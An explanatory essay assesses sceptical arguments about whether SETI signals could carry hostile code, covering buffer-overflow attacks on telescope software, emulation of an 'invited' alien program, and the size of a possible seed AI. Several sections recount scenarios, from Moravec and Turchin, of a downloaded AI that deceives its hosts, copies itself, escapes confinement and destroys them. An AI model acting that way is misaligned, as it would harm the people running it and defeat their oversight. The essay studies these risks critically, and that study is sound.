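# The Sceptical Case Against Treating Alien Messages as a Serious Hazard

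## What is feared from an alien message, and what a sceptic must show

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the part of astronomy that looks for evidence of technology beyond Earth. It began in 1960 with Project Ozma, in which the astronomer Frank Drake listened for artificial radio signals from other stars. SETI involves only listening and looking. Transmitting to the stars is a separate activity with its own controversy. Some writers argue that even listening is dangerous, because a signal could carry hostile computer code or a hostile artificial intelligence (AI). Few astronomers share this fear. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) reports broad agreement among scientists that SETI is not dangerous, while granting that it carries a small risk. Those who doubt the danger have good reasons, but these differ in kind and do not all support the same conclusion.

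Astronomers hope to find a technosignature, which is any observable evidence of technology beyond Earth, whether or not its makers meant it to be detected. The *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), a set of voluntary principles from the International Academy of Astronautics for handling a detection (the 2026 Declaration), lists narrow-band radio signals, laser light, excess infrared from large-scale energy use, odd measurements that a huge structure might cause, and artefacts. Most of these contain no message. For example, waste heat from a swarm of power stations around a star would reveal little more than that somebody built them.

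A message is a signal from which a receiver can recover information. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, told Cooper that the impact of a detection depends a lot on whether the signal is a single tone or has been modulated, meaning varied in a pattern that encodes something. The Wow! signal, a strong burst that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977, had no content that anyone could detect, so it could not have hurt anybody even if aliens sent it. Finding a signal is also far easier than decoding one. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the SETI group at Berkeley, said in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that the group did not try to decode whatever triggered its search software.

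The worry is mainly about messages that contain programs. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, separates static content from algorithms that the receiver's own machines would run. Static content might do harm too. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, imagine a one-line announcement that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. Such harm would result from what people believed and would not require a computer.

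### Two routes to harm

In a direct attack, a signal takes over a receiving computer while people are handling it only as data, without anyone deciding to run it. Siemion explained to io9 how this might happen. Software sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. Senders who knew that software and the computer running it very deeply might devise a sequence of signals that overfills the buffer, and the computer might then execute part of the signal as instructions. Siemion thought the chance of this was extraordinarily low, and added that aliens who knew that much about Earth's electronics would do better to target satellite downlink stations or mobile phones.

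An invited program is one that people knowingly choose to run. In Hippke and Learned's example, a large message opens with a declaration of friendship and the offer of a galactic library. The library is an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions, and the message includes instructions for starting it. The library is the bait, meaning the promise or threat meant to make people run the program.

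Most objections apply much more strongly to one route than to the other. Code has to fit the machine that runs it, which is a severe problem for a direct attack on computers the attacker has never seen. It is a much smaller problem for an invited program, because the senders can describe a simple computer in the message and leave human engineers to imitate it. Doubts about whether anyone could understand an alien text count mainly against the invited program. They hardly affect the direct attack, because a message can overflow a buffer whether or not anyone can read it.

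A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) made the same distinction and argued that a signal that worked as a virus would be strong evidence that it came from Earth, because computer viruses exploit particular flaws in particular machines. The reader thought an interstellar Trojan horse, a program that people run themselves, was the more coherent idea.

### Where the worry came from

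The full idea of the invited program, including the bait, is almost as old as SETI. In autumn 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a seven-part serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the scriptwriter John Elliot. Drake's project inspired Hoyle. In the story, a new radio telescope picks up a signal that contains plans for a computer, a program for it and data to process. The British government builds the computer, which issues instructions for making living cells and eventually a young woman, Andromeda. Well before she exists, one scientist is sure that the machine has its own agenda, but nobody heeds his warnings. Andromeda then designs missiles that bring down a foreign missile over Britain, and the government decides to make full use of her.

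In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that in one area, instead of sending a picture of a cat, "you can send the cat itself", as recorded in Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*. Unlike a picture of a machine, a transmitted program is the thing itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec based a scenario on this in his book *Mind Children* (1988). As Turchin retells it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, people download an AI from space because it offers them new opportunities. It deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses the planet's resources to transmit itself onward.

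Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, raised the subject at a scientific conference in 2002. *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan 2004), the printed version of his talk, addressed the objection that the idiosyncratic logic and code of Earth's computers form an impenetrable firewall. It suggested ways to test this objection and to decontaminate signals. His longer paper, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2006), dealt largely with how much data a message could carry. Carrigan estimated, according to a summary by Centauri Dreams, that a desktop operating system took up about 1 gigabyte and an education through graduate school 1 to 10 gigabytes. He argued that even existing technology could send such amounts between stars cheaply, and that a message could easily be so large that its purpose would not be apparent.

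The press covered Carrigan's paper before it was published and focused on the direct attack. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, told readers of the *Guardian* that Carrigan was worried about SETI@home, a Berkeley project that sent telescope data over the internet to volunteers' home computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called the idea the most bizarre example of such a threat to date. Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, replied at length with a calculation of how unlikely a blind attack on an unknown computer would be. This reply was relevant because Carrigan never gave up the idea that a signal might infect computers unaided. But his 2006 paper also discussed bait that might lead people to build a dangerous device, which a calculation about blind attacks does not address.

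Later writers mostly dropped the virus and kept the Trojan horse. Alexey Turchin, of the Foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow, has worked out the scenario in the most detail, over several drafts. An early one, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, named Hoyle and Moravec as forerunners. In the later draft, the payload is a seed AI, a compact program that can learn and improve itself until it is very capable. A complete attack has five parts: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, the bait, blueprints for a simple computer, and the program. Turchin also argues that messages which make their receivers rebroadcast them would come to outnumber all others, by a kind of selection. In a 2018 paper that Turchin's later draft cites, the astronomer Hippke and the physicist Learned argued that nobody can certify a complex message as safe, because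 analysing it takes a computer and no confinement of an alien AI is sure to hold.

### The chain of conditions

An invited program can do catastrophic harm only if six conditions hold: a sender exists within reach, people detect its message, the message is hostile, people understand it, the program runs, and it does damage that nobody can stop. A direct attack requires all of these except understanding. There is a separate objection to each condition.

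| Link | Main objection | Route it weakens more |
|---|---|---|
| A sender exists within reach | Civilisations may be too rare or too far away | Direct attack |
| People detect the message | Searches may never find one, or may find only a bare technosignature | Invited program |
| The message is hostile | Sending is costly and the sender gains little | Both |
| People understand it | Sender and reader share no language | Invited program |
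| The program runs | Code cannot fit unknown machines; people may refuse to run it | Direct attack |
| Nobody can stop the damage | People can isolate the computer or switch it off | Depends on how capable the program is |

Distance counts more against a direct attack than against an invited program, because the sender of a direct attack must know what human computers are like. Electronic computers date from the 1940s, so news of them has travelled about eighty light years at most, and the attack has to make the journey back. If a signal tailored to such machines is arriving now, its senders can live no more than about forty light years away. The senders of an invited program need no news from Earth and could have transmitted it before there were humans. A direct attack could also work without astronomers ever noticing the signal, which only has to pass through the receiving software. An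 invited program does nothing until people have noticed the signal, recorded it in full and recovered its content.

A message can also count as "hostile" here without a sender who intends harm. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, told io9 that an alien virus would most likely have evolved in the computer network of an advanced civilisation, which may no longer exist. Such a virus would spread without anyone intending it to. Objections that assume alien senders are benevolent or sensible do not apply to it, though an objection about the cost of a powerful transmitter still might.

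If p1 to p6 are the probabilities of the six links in the chain, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then the probability of harm from an invited program is p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6. This product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. A sceptic therefore needs to show only that one link is nearly impossible, while somebody who thinks the danger is serious has to defend all six.

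This is less one-sided than it looks, because the links depend on one another. A sender who wants people to run a program has good reason to make the message easy to find and learn. Turchin's version starts with a beacon and then teaches through pictures that show electronic parts on one side and their symbols on the other. Once the chain assumes a hostile sender, the sceptic therefore has to estimate how hard it would be to read a message designed to be understood, rather than an average alien text.

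Turchin also appeals to a rule of thumb from computer security, that finding one hole is enough to prove a system vulnerable, but proving it safe requires closing every hole. A sceptic who breaks the chain for the direct attack still has to answer the invited program. Breaking the chain for both would still leave other dangers, such as the recipe Turchin imagines for a new source of energy, which begins with quickly compressing ten kilograms of plutonium and ends in planetary disaster. The rule is sound when the question is whether harm is possible, but it does not show how probable the harm is, and a list of conceivable holes can keep growing without making any of them likely.

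### Three things a sceptic might conclude

A sceptic who denies that alien messages are a serious hazard may mean that the harm is impossible. Leech sounds like this when he writes that such attacks are plausible only in Hollywood, but even he claims only near-certainty in the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). To show that the harm is impossible, a sceptic needs a technical argument, for each route, that some necessary step fails however clever the senders are. Facts about computers might provide one for the direct attack. It is hard to see what could provide one for the invited program, where people supply the cooperation that a direct attacker lacks. Claims about what aliens would want cannot show impossibility, since a single exception defeats them.

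A more modest conclusion is that the harm is too improbable to matter. Evidence about motives, costs and distances can support this conclusion, though it could never establish that harm is impossible. The two camps are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Hippke and Learned call the risk "very small (but not zero)" and favour reading a message if one comes. Turchin grants that the necessary combination of conditions is not very probable and that one may regard the risk as minor, but he wants precautions because the loss could be human extinction. The sceptic therefore has to say roughly how low the probability is, how far wrong that estimate might be, and how improbable an extinction must be before people may reasonably ignore it. Leech offers a point of comparison by rating an extinction-class asteroid impact as the greater worry by several orders of magnitude, though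 his figures cover only the direct attack. Cooper's comparison with crossing a road carefully is weaker, since road accidents do not end the species and people know from long experience how often they happen.

The remaining conclusion is that nobody can do anything useful about the hazard, whatever its size. The evidence for this is almost entirely about people and institutions rather than aliens. According to Turchin, Alan Penny accepted that listening might be dangerous but saw no reason to stop, because nobody can determine the probability. Hippke and Learned point out that a repeating signal cannot be contained if amateurs can receive it. Turchin would prefer to postpone SETI until humans have built a strong AI of their own, but he does not expect anyone to adopt this safeguard. Someone can accept all of this and still think the hazard is large, while someone who thinks it is minute may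 still favour a precaution that takes almost no money or effort, such as studying a strange signal on a computer with no network connection.

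## Could a signal take over the computer that receives it?

Carrigan believed that a signal could take over the computer that receives it. *Little green hackers* (Amos, 2005) quotes a passage from his 2006 paper that describes two dangers. One is a virus in the message that takes over the computer. The other is an open message that supplies impenetrable code, or instructions for building hardware to translate it. Only the virus is a direct attack, since people would have to build the translator. Carrigan warned that the damage might come before anyone noticed an attack, as already happens with hackers on Earth, and that there might be no time to switch off the power. He wanted signals to go through decontamination, a precaution that the SETI League compared to the handling of the first Moon rocks in 1969.

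Amos, a computer scientist, replied that a virus can take over a computer only if it is in the machine's own language, or another form the machine can execute, and the machine then executes it. This is right, but Amos added that people would have to run an alien virus knowingly, which is not true of the buffer overflow that Siemion described. According to Turchin, other programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. This separation helps where a machine enforces it. Hackers on Earth have found ways round it, but these require even more detailed knowledge of the target program.

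Carrigan had already raised the "firewall" objection himself in 2004 and wanted somebody to test it. When Sample reported the computer scientists' objection a year later, Carrigan replied only that a risk remained. This was fair, because his critics had so far offered jokes and analogies rather than estimates. But his comparison with hackers on Earth fails because those hackers can buy the same computers as their victims and study the same software.

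### Leech's calculation

By December 2005, Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, had made an estimate using assumptions that favoured the senders. He assumed that the senders and the astronomers each have an antenna the size of the 305-metre Arecibo dish, and that the astronomers track the signal perfectly and record every bit. He also assumed that the senders have guessed that human computers use binary, group bits in eights and number the locations in memory with addresses about 32 bits long. In his scenario, the senders also know that programmers often forget to check whether incoming data fits its buffer, and the astronomers' software contains this mistake.

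The attack targets the stack, an area of memory where a running program keeps temporary data. The stack also holds a return address, the location of the instruction the computer will carry out after finishing its current task. If a signal overfills a buffer on the stack, the excess can overwrite the return address. An attacker who replaces it with the location of the signal's own data can make the computer run that data as a program.

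To manage this, the senders must know what lies between the buffer and the return address. Leech supposed that radio astronomy software might arrange its stack in 10⁸ different ways, and that each attempt to match one would take between 256 and 4,096 bytes. At about 10 kilobytes a second, sending all the attempts would take a month even if each were only 256 bytes. The senders must also supply the right new address. Leech allowed 64 places where the stack might begin, each uncertain by about 10 million addresses, and rounded the total up to 10⁹ possible addresses. The layout and the address must both be right in the same attempt, so each attempt has about one chance in 10¹⁷ of working. Sending every combination would take some 80 million years, and on average the senders would succeed in half that time.

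The senders would still need a harmful program to run. Leech estimated that 400 bytes might be enough to wreck a computer and another 400 to spread the program to others. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long. Since the senders do not know the processor's instructions, they would have to try bytes at random. Leech guessed that about a billion of all possible 800-byte sequences would work as a virus.

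A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 400 bytes, or about 10⁹⁶³, not the 10⁹⁸⁰ he gives. This error carries through to his final figure.

| Quantity | Leech's figure | Recalculated from his assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible addresses | about 10⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| Time to send every layout with every address | 80 million years | 81 million years at 256 bytes a try; 1.3 billion at 4,096 |
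| Sequences of 400 bytes | 10⁹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁶³ |
| Sequences of 800 bytes | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁹²⁷ |
| Chance that one try does everything | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸ | 10⁻¹⁹³⁵ |

The guess that only a billion sequences would work is a bigger problem than the exponents. If a virus needs just 100 bytes, the other 700 can take any value, so the number of working sequences is far larger. The odds then depend on the length of the shortest working program. For a 100-byte program they are about one in 10²⁴¹, which is better for the senders by well over a thousand orders of magnitude but makes no practical difference.

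The assumption of blind guessing does make a difference, because the huge numbers apply only if the senders don't know the machine. A sender with a copy of the program could look up the right layout instead of trying 10⁸ of them. The whole attack would then be about a thousand bytes long, take a tenth of a second to transmit, and need only a flaw to exploit. Leech maintains that nobody can attack a properly constructed program through its data, but he does not suggest that all astronomical software is properly constructed.

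Partial knowledge would help the senders very little. The link could carry about 300 million attempts of this size a year, so senders who somehow had a perfect virus, but had to guess the layout and the address, would still need more than 300 million years. Blind attacks of this kind on Earth rely on seeing how the target responds, as Leech points out, but senders ten light years away would wait twenty years for each response, if they could see one at all.

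Leech was amused to find himself defending "security through obscurity", the idea that a system is safe because outsiders do not know how it works. Security experts usually despise it because outsiders tend to find out. The sceptic's case against the direct attack therefore depends on whether aliens could learn how the receiving computer works.

### What distant senders could know

Seth Shostak, the SETI Institute's senior astronomer, argued in an article on the institute's website that aliens more than 40 light years away cannot know that humans have personal computers, and that aliens more than 80 light years away cannot know that humans have computers of any kind. These distances allow only for the news to reach the aliens. Their signal must also travel back, which halves the distances, so a signal that exploits personal computers and arrives now must come from within about 20 light years.

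The return journey also affects Carrigan's numbers. *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a Space.com article from November 2003, reports his point that Earth's early broadcasts had travelled some 50 light years, far enough to reach about 400 stars, and that a civilisation there might have answered at once. But an answer could have arrived by 2003 only from within about 25 light years. If the stars are spread evenly, about 50 of the 400 are that close.

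In 2005, the security company F-Secure considered an attack sent from 25 light years away. The senders would have had to transmit it in 1980, using what they had learned from television programmes that left Earth in 1955. From these programmes, they would have had to predict 32-bit Intel processors and the details of the Windows programming interface. They would also have had to find a flaw in the SETI@home software before any human hacker did.

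News from Earth takes more than four years to reach even the closest star, so an attack from there would rely on information at least eight years old when it arrived. The attackers would also need details such as how a particular program arranges its memory, and a television broadcast contains very little about that. Intelligent aliens might work out that a technological species would use binary, but they could not deduce the many features of human computers that are accidents. Leech gives the example of network standards. Most computers now communicate through a set of rules called TCP/IP, but engineers also built X.25, DECnet and many others, and one of those could have become the standard instead. A virus that cannot use the local network cannot spread beyond the computer that received it.

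Senders who don't know what computer will receive their signal might try to write a virus that works on many kinds. Ćirković told io9 that this is unpromising because a virus is effective in proportion to how specialised it is, and one meant for unknown alien networks would have to be "general to a fantastic degree". This is a rule of thumb, but it has a solid basis, since different processors interpret the same bytes differently. Even SETI@home ran on a great variety of machines. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, list Intel and ARM processors, graphics chips from several makers, and four operating systems, for which the team built dozens of versions of its program. The variety would be less of an obstacle to a sender who knew about it, since they could target Windows machines, which did 71% of the computing.

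The light-travel argument assumes that the senders watch Earth from their home star, but a probe hidden in the solar system could listen to current transmissions. If it could also reach the internet, it could read the SETI@home source code, which the developers made public. Nobody has found such a probe, and if one did exist, SETI would be a strange target for it. Satellite downlink stations and billions of mobile phones are built to respond to the signals they receive, so Siemion's remark about easier targets applies most strongly to a probe, and giving up SETI would not protect those devices.

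### What happens to a signal at the telescope

Shostak also told Space.com, in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, that all radio searches average incoming signals over seconds or even minutes, which smooths away any detailed message. He compared the averaging to a microbe filter.

In Breakthrough Listen, a large search programme, for example, computers turn the raw voltages from the telescope into tables of the power received at each frequency. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019), which covers 1,327 nearby stars, reports that the team looked for artificial signals in a table with one entry about every 18 seconds. Leech's transmitter would send almost two million bits in that time. According to *A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars* (2020), such tables would be no use for interpreting a signal that varied just once a second, and nobody can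 reconstruct the voltages from them, because the conversion discards part of the information. A paper on the programme's data formats, also titled *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019), reports that the team usually deletes the voltages to make room for the next observing session. The tables take up about 2% as much space as the voltages.

But Shostak's "all" is too strong. Breakthrough Listen also produces a table with an entry every 349 microseconds, which is useful for studying pulsars. A very powerful message sent at 100 bits a second, the rate Turchin suggests, would vary slowly enough to show up in that table. Shostak himself made an exception for optical searches, which look for laser flashes and could easily record a long string of ones and zeros. Korpela and colleagues also confirm that SETI@home distributed unaveraged samples to more than 100,000 home computers.

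The data those computers received still differed greatly from the bits that a sender might have transmitted. The recorder at Arecibo sampled the radio waves 2.5 million times a second and kept only two bits per sample. Software in Berkeley then split the recording into 256 narrow frequency bands, cut each band into pieces 107 seconds long, converted the samples to a new format and usually encoded them as text. A signal as fast as Leech's would spread over roughly ten of these bands, so no single piece would contain all of it. To place one chosen byte in a volunteer's computer, the senders would have to foresee every step of this processing and overcome the receiver's random noise.

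The senders face a further difficulty that Leech did not consider, because the receiver's clock fixes how much data reaches the buffer. An elaborate alien signal produces exactly as many samples a second as an empty patch of sky. The senders could influence the amount of data only at a later stage, when the program lists the unusual peaks it has found. Korpela and colleagues tested this stage, among others, on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. The program found 1,058,290 peaks when they let it finish, but under its normal settings it stops after 30. This list was the most obvious place for an overflow, and it had a limit, though the software may have had other flaws.

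The Voyager test also illustrates Siemion's statement that searches never execute or decode their input. Voyager's transmission carries real data, and the program reported properties such as the signal's power, frequency and drift without extracting any of that data. The later stages of SETI@home used only reports of this kind. A companion paper, *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team reduced about 12 billion detections to some 200 candidates without needing to know what any of the signals meant. The team is observing those candidates again with the FAST radio telescope in China.

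However, "never executed" describes how the software is supposed to work, and a direct attack makes software do something it is not supposed to do. Siemion admitted to io9 that his group checked its input less rigorously than a security-conscious programmer would check the input to an internet application. The exception was SETI@home, which he said competent security professionals had vetted thoroughly. If he was right, the software at the observatories was weaker than the software on the home computers Carrigan worried about. The only hackers Korpela and colleagues mention were volunteers trying to get credit for work their computers had not done.

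### When astronomers record the content

Averaging gives the least protection when a message is real, because astronomers who find a convincing signal will want to record everything in it, and some recording happens long before that. *Machine Vision and Deep Learning for Classification of Radio SETI Signals* (2019) reports that the system at the Allen Telescope Array in California saved raw voltages from a band about 600 hertz wide around every candidate signal. It found 1,000 to 10,000 candidates per hour of observing and collected 100 million recordings. The band is much too narrow to carry Leech's 10 kilobytes a second, but it could carry a slow message.

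Other teams keep raw data so that later researchers can analyse it in new ways. The search of 31 Sun-like stars preserved its voltages for this reason. According to *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026), the project keeps about a petabyte of selected data a year and makes it public, although a single telescope can generate that much in a day. The rules for handling a detection also favour keeping data. The revision that led to the 2026 Declaration strengthened the provisions on long-term archiving, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025). The draft that Cooper quotes asks astronomers to record and securely store all data bearing on the evidence, as far as they can.

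Storing a message does not run it, and the senders know no more about the archive's computers than they did about the telescope's. The computers are more exposed once analysts recover the original bits, because the data then contains exactly the bytes the senders chose, without noise. Hippke and Learned argue that a complex message would also need software to display and search it. People would probably write some of that software in a hurry and make the usual mistakes, but they would write it after the message arrived, so the senders could not have studied it before transmitting.

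Carrigan's advice does not fit the direct attack very well. He told Space.com, in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, that astronomers could handle a message of less than a hundred kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without too many precautions. But a hundred kilobytes could hold more than 250 copies of the Slammer worm. A short message is safer only if the danger comes from a large program that people run on purpose. Carrigan also expected the senders to compress a long message and include the method for decompressing it. Anyone who follows that method is already running an algorithm the senders wrote, and the senders do not need to know what computer it runs on.

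## Could an alien program run on human machines if people helped it?

To run an invited program, human engineers would write an emulator for the computer that the message describes. An emulator makes one computer imitate another, as when people play old video games on new machines. Nobody has to guess the layout of a stack or the instructions of a processor, so Leech's enormous odds do not apply. The objection about unknown hardware holds only if a computer is hard to describe in a message, or if any program worth sending would be too large to transmit or too demanding to run.

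### Describing a computer in a message

A very simple computer can carry out any computation. The standard example is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some tables make the machine universal, meaning it can imitate every other Turing machine once somebody puts a description of that machine on its tape. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, trace the search for the smallest universal machine to a question the mathematician Claude Shannon raised in 1956. By 1962 Minsky had found one with seven states and four symbols, so its table has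 at most 28 entries.

Minsky also suggested sending a series of pictures that would teach the receivers to build a computer and run a program on it, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019). The pictures might look distorted on a planet where light bends differently, but this would do no harm because a circuit depends only on which parts connect to which.

*Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) describes how Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest Turing machines one by one. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops, and all the others counted. Minsky concluded that aliens who explored simple processes would find the same ones that humans do, though he called his own arguments very weak. Counting is much simpler than universal computation, and Neary and Woods list many different small universal machines,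 so the senders might pick one that no human has studied. That would hardly matter to engineers who could read the senders' notation, since they would only have to follow the machine's table of rules.

In Turchin's scheme, the senders likewise transmit blueprints for a simple computer and then a program to run on it. He does not expect anybody to build the computer, because an ordinary computer can emulate it.

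The programmer Paul Fitzpatrick has written a message of roughly this kind, called CosmicOS. The current version, which CosmicOS's *Coding for contact* presents in full, is a sequence of 303,242 symbols of four kinds, and compresses to about 25 kilobytes. It begins with basic mathematics and logic, then covers functions and lists, and later includes a model of a Turing machine and a simulation of logic gates. An earlier version contained a minimal interpreter for the Java virtual machine, an imaginary computer that real computers imitate to run Java programs, and a tiny game to run on the interpreter. Every statement in that version comes out true when the reader applies the rules correctly, so readers can test their emulator as they build it. At two bits a symbol, the current version would take 1.7 hours to send at Turchin's rate of 100 bits a second.

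### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain a theorem that limits how much the choice of computer can matter. Let K₁(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints a string of bits x in one universal programming language, and K₂(x) the length of the shortest in another. The invariance theorem states that, for every x,

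|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where the constant C depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof uses a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. Suppose that the shortest Java program for some string is a million bits long, and that a compiler from Java written in the language LISP takes 50,000 bits. The compiler followed by the Java program is then a LISP program of 1,050,000 bits that prints the same string, so the shortest LISP program cannot be longer than that. The same compiler works for a Java program of a billion bits, where the extra 50,000 hardly count. Strictly, the theorem covers programs that print something and stop, but an emulator can equally well run a program that keeps going and responds to questions.

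The senders can therefore write their program for whatever computer they like, and the receivers need to add only one emulator, however long the program is. Unlike the sender of a direct attack, they can also test the program thoroughly at home, because it will behave the same way on every correct emulator.

The theorem does not guarantee that C is small, and two awkward languages might need an enormous compiler. But the senders can choose a simple language, and humans have found some very simple ones. For the IOCCC, a contest for obscure programs in the C programming language, John Tromp wrote an interpreter for a universal language in 650 bytes. An interpreter for that language written in itself takes only 29 bytes.

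The theorem also does not limit how long a program takes to run, and Turchin is too optimistic about this. He argues that a modern computer could emulate the simple machine at trillions of operations a second, so that even the most complex program would run quite quickly. Neary and Woods have shown that small universal machines are much faster than people used to think, because their running time does not grow exponentially. But some of the efficient ones may still take around t² steps to imitate a Turing machine that runs for t steps, and some of the smallest may take around t⁶. If t is a trillion, t² is 10²⁴, which would take about 32,000 years at a trillion steps a second.

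Turchin himself mentions a remedy, which is for the first computer to run a short program that describes a faster one. If the second computer can access any part of its memory directly, as ordinary computers do, engineers can imitate each of its instructions with a modest number of their own. This makes emulation practical for most purposes, though perhaps not for a large AI. A model that uses a trillion parameters, the numbers an AI system learns in training, to produce each word needs about two trillion arithmetic operations per word. An emulator that managed a billion operations a second would take more than half an hour per word. Human-built AI systems avoid this delay by doing many multiplications at once on special chips, but engineers could use those chips for an alien program only if they recognised which parts of it to rewrite.

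Emulation also confines the program to the memory of the imaginary computer. The program cannot reach files or networks unless people connect them or the emulator has a flaw. Turchin's senders therefore need people to give the program data about the outside world as well as to start it. People would probably allow it some contact, since they would gain nothing from a program that never produced output.

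### Size, errors and transmission time

How long a program takes to send depends on its size and the data rate. According to The Space Review, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft with a 100-watt transmitter and a three-metre dish, can send 6 megabits a second by radio to a 70-metre receiver 100 million kilometres away. From ten light years it would manage about 200 bits a year. With a gigawatt of power and a 70-metre dish, the rate from ten light years rises to about 35 kilobits a second. The rate falls with the square of the distance, so the same equipment 1,000 light years away would send only 3 or 4 bits a second.

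Centauri Dreams gives an example of a laser signal that existing detectors could record easily. The senders use 20 colours, with about ten pulses a second in each. The length of each pulse carries two bits and the gap before the next carries eight, for a total of about 2,000 bits a second.

The human genome is a common yardstick for the size of a program that can learn. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, or about 6 gigabits. Current AI models are often much larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would take up about 8 terabits at 8 bits per parameter.

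| What the senders transmit | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 2,000 bits a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicOS | 0.6 megabits | 1.7 hours | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| A genome-sized program | 6 gigabits | 2 years | 5 weeks | 17 hours |
| A model with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | 32 gigabits | 10 years | 6 months | 4 days |
| A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each | 8 terabits | 2,500 years | 130 years | 2.5 years |

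Turchin wants the whole message to repeat within about a year, and says 100 bits a second would deliver 1 gigabit in that time. The correct figure is about 3 gigabits, still only half a genome. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would be practically impossible to receive, because people would have to keep recording for longer than any observatory has existed. But at 100 kilobits a second, few programs would be too large to send, and senders who have enough power can use more channels.

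Errors in transmission are a weaker objection. One wrong bit can ruin a program, though in a picture it is usually only a speck. Suppose noise flips one bit in every thousand. If the senders transmit a genome-sized program three times and the receivers take a majority vote on each bit, about 18,000 wrong bits remain. Five copies leave about 60, and seven will probably leave none. However, sending seven copies at 100 bits a second takes 13 years.

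McConnell recommends a better method, Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers already use for storage discs and space communication. One common version adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data, which makes the message 14% longer, and can repair any 16 wrong bytes in the resulting block. With the same noise, the chance that any block of the genome-sized program would be beyond repair is well under one in a thousand.

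However, McConnell points out that data in such a code looks random to anyone who does not know the code. He proposes sending the decoder as a program in a plain part of the message. The decoder would be small enough for the senders to repeat it many times. They could also divide the message into segments that people can reassemble in any order. This would help because the Earth's rotation regularly turns a telescope away from the source, and nobody is likely to start recording at the beginning.

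### Whether a small seed AI can exist

Nobody knows whether a program of a few gigabits could become capable enough to threaten humanity. That it could is one of the two main premises of Turchin's argument, and he tries to make the premise less demanding. He says the program would not have to be conscious or pass for human, but it would have to beat people in several "games" and have superhuman expertise in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory. Turchin considers this probable because programs already win at chess. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and playing it well does not give a program any knowledge of electronics or of how to persuade people.

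The genome is better evidence, because it is fairly small and leads to brains that can learn languages and do science. However, a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the brain then needs a body and some twenty years of experience. A seed AI would also have to do considerably better than produce a human being, starting on an unfamiliar planet with whatever information people gave it.

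A sceptic also cannot treat the size of current AI models as the minimum for a program with their abilities, because somebody may find a way to fit those abilities into much less space. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every string, and that even when an approximation is good, there is no way to tell how close it is.

The senders could shorten the message by sending a program that learns instead of one that has already learned. The code that trains a language model built by humans can be a few thousand lines long, even when the finished model takes up terabits. But training also requires an enormous amount of data and months of work by thousands of specialised chips. An alien learning program might be far more efficient. McConnell suggests that a civilisation with eons to work on AI might have found better ways to build it than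 humans have. If it has not, a message short enough to send easily would contain a program that only a large data centre could train.

### Would anyone run it?

Siemion admitted to io9 that a Trojan horse was possible, but he doubted that humanity would ever blindly follow instructions from another civilisation. He said that human cultures come to trust one another in small steps over decades and centuries, and that trust in aliens might take many thousands of years. Perhaps a cautious species ought to behave this way, but humanity does not make such decisions as a single body, and one person is enough to run an emulator.

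Sceptics in online discussions often add that nobody would be foolish enough to run alien code without first translating it into something people could read and check. This is hard to reconcile with another common objection, that alien software would be too strange to understand. One reader of McConnell's article, a scientific programmer for over 13 years, doubted that anyone could make sense of it because he or she had often struggled with code that colleagues had written recently. Another reader replied that people regularly work out what malicious software does, even when its makers have deliberately made it hard to read. If the first reader is right, people could not check the alien code, but the emulator could still run it, because running a program takes much less understanding than checking it.

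Even good analysts might be unable to show that the program was safe. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers a space probe that meets an alien AI more capable than itself, and argues that there is no general way to prove such a program safe. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. In practice, this is harder for systems that learn from examples, which McConnell compares to black boxes because an observer cannot predict how they will respond. People use such systems anyway, though so far they have known who made them.

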